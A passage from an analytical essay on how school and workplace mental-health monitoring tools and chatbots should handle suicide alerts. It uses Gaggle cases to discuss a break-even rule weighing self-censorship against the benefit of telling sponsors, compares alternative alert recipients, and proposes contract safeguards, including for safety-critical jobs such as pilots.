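Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle, which scans what students write on school accounts and alerts officials to signs of danger. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents to the district in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 from homework. One student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health." Officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

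In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may be alive because of the alerts, while others may have gone through a frightening examination for nothing, and the published figures don't show how many were in each group. Researchers writing in Time point out that nobody has documented what happens to students after an alert, or how many students at risk the software misses.

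Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The digital rights group EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself. More importantly, a student's survival after an alert doesn't show that the student would have died without it. Gaggle's monitoring also differs from a sponsored chatbot, which has access only to what its users decide to type. Monitored students don't have to choose to confide in anyone, so the software can flag those who would never open a wellbeing chatbot.

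### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how much self-censorship notification can afford. Let b0 be the average benefit per disclosed crisis when only a helpline or clinician responds, and b1 the average benefit when the sponsor is also told. A benefit of 0 means that the response changes nothing, and 1 means that it prevents all the harm the crisis would have done. Let c be the share of crisis disclosures lost through self-censorship. Notification is better only if

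(1 − c) × b1 > b0.

Suppose the benefit per user who discloses a crisis is 0.4 without notification (b0) and 0.5 with it (b1), and that 100 users would disclose a crisis if the sponsor never found out. Without notification, the total benefit is 100 × 0.4 = 40. With notification, it is 45 if 10 of those users keep quiet, 40 if 20 do, and 35 if 30 do. Notification therefore lowers the total benefit once c, the share who keep quiet, passes 20%, even though it helps every user who still discloses.

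The general threshold is c = 1 − b0/b1, so it depends only on the ratio of the two benefits. If self-censorship were 36%, the rough estimate from the National Guard study, b1 would have to be at least 0.4 ÷ 0.64 = 0.625, which means that telling the sponsor would have to improve the response by more than half. That would be harder to achieve where a clinician already calls every user in danger than at a small college whose chatbot only displays a phone number. If b0 at that college is 0.1 and b1 is 0.3, notification does more good than harm until two thirds of disclosures are lost.

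The rule assumes that users who keep quiet get no help, but some will call a friend or a crisis line instead. If they gain 0.2 on average, the threshold in the main example rises from 20% to 33%. But the police study suggested that people with the worst symptoms hide the most. If so, the lost disclosures would be those where help was worth most, and the threshold would fall.

False alerts make notification look worse. Let f be the number of false alerts the sponsor receives for each crisis that users would disclose without notification, and h the harm that each one does, on the same scale. The rule becomes

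(1 − c) × b1 − f × h > b0.

In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, the classifier produced about 1.1 false alerts for each true one. If each false alert does a twentieth as much harm as an average crisis (h = 0.05), the threshold drops from 20% to 9%. If h is 0.1, notification does more harm than good even when nobody holds back. A clinician who checks every alert first could reduce false alerts to about two for every 17 true ones, raising the threshold to about 19% when h is 0.05. In Lawrence, officials dismissed nearly two alerts for each one they took seriously. At that rate, notification could be worthwhile only if h were below about 0.05.

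Nobody has measured h. Vendors could publish f now, and they could estimate c with an experiment that assigns workplaces to different rules. Until they do, estimates of c have to rely on data from soldiers and police officers, or on what people say they would do. In *Understanding the Profile and Needs of Abused Men*, for example, 65% of callers to a British helpline said they would not have called one that wasn't confidential, but they may have overestimated how strongly they would have reacted.

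The two benefits are the hardest to measure, because suicide is so rare that a trial would need enormous numbers of users to detect a difference in deaths. Researchers could more easily compare how many users are in treatment, still employed or enrolled, and free of suicidal thoughts three months after an alert. The values of 0.4 and 0.5 are only illustrations, and b1 could be lower than b0 if sponsors tend to respond badly.

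### Who else could be told

A vendor doesn't have to choose between telling the sponsor and telling no one. The main alternatives differ in who learns what.

| Who gets the alert | What they learn | What the sponsor's decision makers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor clinician | The conversation, and the user's name if the vendor has it | Nothing about the individual |
| User-chosen contact | That suicide came up, but not what the user wrote | Nothing |
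| Emergency services only | Name, location and the immediate danger | Nothing, unless an ambulance comes to the workplace or campus |
| Campus counselor walled off from administrators | Name, and as much of the conversation as care requires | Nothing without the student's permission |
| Sponsor's security staff, for a specific threat to others | Name, the threat and the intended victim | The same, if they have to act on it |

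A vendor clinician can ask whether the user has a plan, dismiss most false alerts and call an ambulance if necessary. Lyra Health's chatbot already alerts the company's own staff. According to Lyra, a human coach switches the chatbot on only after the client explicitly consents, and the client can have it switched off at any time. But a vendor's clinician may be far away, or the vendor may not have one. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school monitoring companies and found that six reported having people review alerts and only two offered crisis response by their own staff.

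Vendors can also misuse the data they hold. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) describes how Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit helpline, shared anonymized conversations with a for-profit company it had created to build customer service software. The helpline stopped sharing them after a public outcry in 2022. A clinician's duty of confidentiality should therefore cover disclosures to the vendor's commercial staff as well as to the sponsor.

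Users trust a contact they chose themselves, which is a great advantage. OpenAI has offered this option in its consumer chatbot, ChatGPT, since May (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of suicide, it warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation. Trained reviewers then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that suicide came up, with a request to check in but none of the chat.

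An hour is a long time in an emergency, and some users have nobody suitable to name as a contact. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also says the feature works only in personal accounts, so employees and students can't turn it on in a work or university account.

Another service, the National Overdose Response Service, is a phone line that combines a human operator with a contact the caller designates. *Characteristics and Risk of Adverse Mental Health Events Amongst Users* reports 28 mental health emergencies on the line between December 2020 and April 2023. Staff resolved 18 of them by talking to the caller, while the other ten needed an ambulance or the designated contact. The sample is small, but it suggests that most such calls can end without sending anyone to the caller.

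Calling only the emergency services gets help to someone whose life is in danger without involving anyone who controls their job or degree. This is roughly how 988 handles its most serious calls. The main risk is that the police response goes wrong. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites data showing mental illness or a substance use disorder in 21% of deaths involving the police. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of American adults worried that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement, so leaving out the sponsor won't end self-censorship. Vendors should ask for a mental health crisis team where one exists.

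Campus counselors are close by, know the university and can arrange an extension without giving the reason. American law already separates them from other staff in some ways. For example, universities must publish campus crime statistics, but professional counselors don't have to report crimes they hear about in sessions. This separation can fail when the university's interests are at stake. In late 2014, the University of Oregon's lawyers obtained a student's therapy records from the campus counseling center without her permission. She had accused three basketball players of rape and was about to sue the university, which later settled for $800,000. A rule that separates counselors from administrators should also cover the university's lawyers.

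Finally, a vendor could tell the sponsor only about a specific threat to someone else. The benefit is obvious if the intended victim works in the same building. Lurye describes a Florida high school where monitoring software caught a threatening message about a teacher that two students had typed and then deleted. Staff took the students away within about five minutes, according to another student.

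Notifying the sponsor can do harm when someone mistakes a joke for a threat. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old whose classmates had teased her by calling her "Mexican" replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and the police arrested her the same morning and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. A clinician who read the whole exchange before anyone called the police might have prevented the arrest, though Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence.

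### Safeguards in the organization

Whichever recipient a sponsor chooses, the contract should say that the vendor will not give the sponsor data about individuals, including names, login dates and risk scores, even on request. Any exception should specify the danger that justifies it and who will receive the data. A phrase like "as permitted by law" is too loose. The sponsor gives up some control under such a contract, but if managers ask who has been using the chatbot, it can honestly say that it doesn't know.

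Employees and students should have a say before the sponsor buys the tool. In *The EMPOWER Occupational e–Mental Health Intervention Implementation Checklist*, Raggi, Bernard and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 people with experience of mental health programs, mostly in the public sector. They considered a guarantee of anonymity and confidentiality one of the three most important conditions, and also suggested talking to workers and trade unions. *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) reports that after students sued over Gaggle, the Lawrence school district replaced it with different monitoring software without a school board vote. Employees and students should therefore also have a say in replacements and major updates.

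The contract also needs to guarantee an independent check of how the alerts work, because vendors may refuse one later. MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* includes a 2024 reply, apparently from Gaggle, in which the writer declined to answer the Lawrence district's questions fully because of intellectual property concerns and instead offered publicly available material on the software's effectiveness. An auditor should count true and false alerts, look for missed crises, and find out what happened to the users.

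Audits and record requests can themselves expose private information. Newsday reported that when The Seattle Times and the Associated Press investigated school surveillance, they received almost 3,500 sensitive student documents by mistake, and anyone with the link could have read them. An auditor should work on the vendor's premises and take away only totals.

A non-retaliation rule is hard to enforce, but aviation offers a useful model. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA program, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection works because NASA has no power to punish the pilots. An employer could similarly have an outside reviewer check for retaliation by comparing alerts with later dismissals, demotions and compulsory leaves. Human resources couldn't do this without learning who had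 been in crisis.

Users also need a plain statement of who will be notified. RAND, a research institute, advises schools to tell students and caregivers about suicide monitoring, according to K-12 Dive. For a workplace chatbot, the first screen might read: "If you write that you may kill yourself, a nurse who works for the vendor will read your messages and call you. She may send an ambulance. She will tell your employer only if you threaten to hurt someone at work."

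### Safety-critical jobs

The hardest case is an employee who could kill other people by doing the job. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight deliberately crashed the plane into the French Alps with 150 people on board. French investigators found that a doctor had suspected he was psychotic two weeks before the crash and had recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither the doctor nor the co-pilot told the airline. A clinician bound to complete secrecy could have done little more than plead with him.

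Under the break-even rule, higher stakes alone do not strengthen the case for notification, because they multiply b0 and b1 equally. The case is stronger for pilots because the airline can take a pilot off tomorrow's flight, which a clinician can't do. If a clinician alone would prevent a tenth of the expected harm and the clinician and airline together would prevent half, notification is worthwhile until c reaches 80%.

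But self-censorship is also likely to be strong in these jobs, as the survey of American pilots suggested. A student pilot at the University of North Dakota died by suicide in 2021. His parents said he had hidden his depression because he feared he would no longer be allowed to fly. The investigators of the Germanwings crash recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality, but they also wanted airlines to offer peer support and reduce pilots' fear of losing their income. European airlines now have to give pilots access to a support program.

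Federal rules for American nuclear power plants already offer a compromise. They prohibit a plant's operator from requiring its EAP to report routinely who has sought help. However, if EAP staff, rather than software, determine that someone is an immediate hazard to himself or others, they must tell the managers responsible for fitness for duty. This requirement is broader than it needs to be, because it also covers an employee who is likely to harm only himself, even if his work would give him no means of doing so.

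A chatbot for pilots could follow a narrower version. If a clinician concluded that a pilot was too unwell to fly safely, she would first urge him to call in sick. If he refused and was due to fly, she would tell a designated aviation doctor that he must not fly until someone had examined him. She would not pass on his messages. Passive suicidal thoughts would lead to an offer of treatment, not a report. The airline would keep paying him during the examination and explain in advance how he could return to work. Pilots would need to know all this before typing anything, and some would still prefer an anonymous helpline.

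The contract should list the safety-critical jobs, because employers might be tempted to call many jobs safety-critical. A reasonable test is whether an employee on the job could kill someone else before anyone could intervene. Pilots, train drivers and crane operators meet this test, but accountants don't. Surgeons are harder to classify because others in the operating room could step in, but perhaps not in time.
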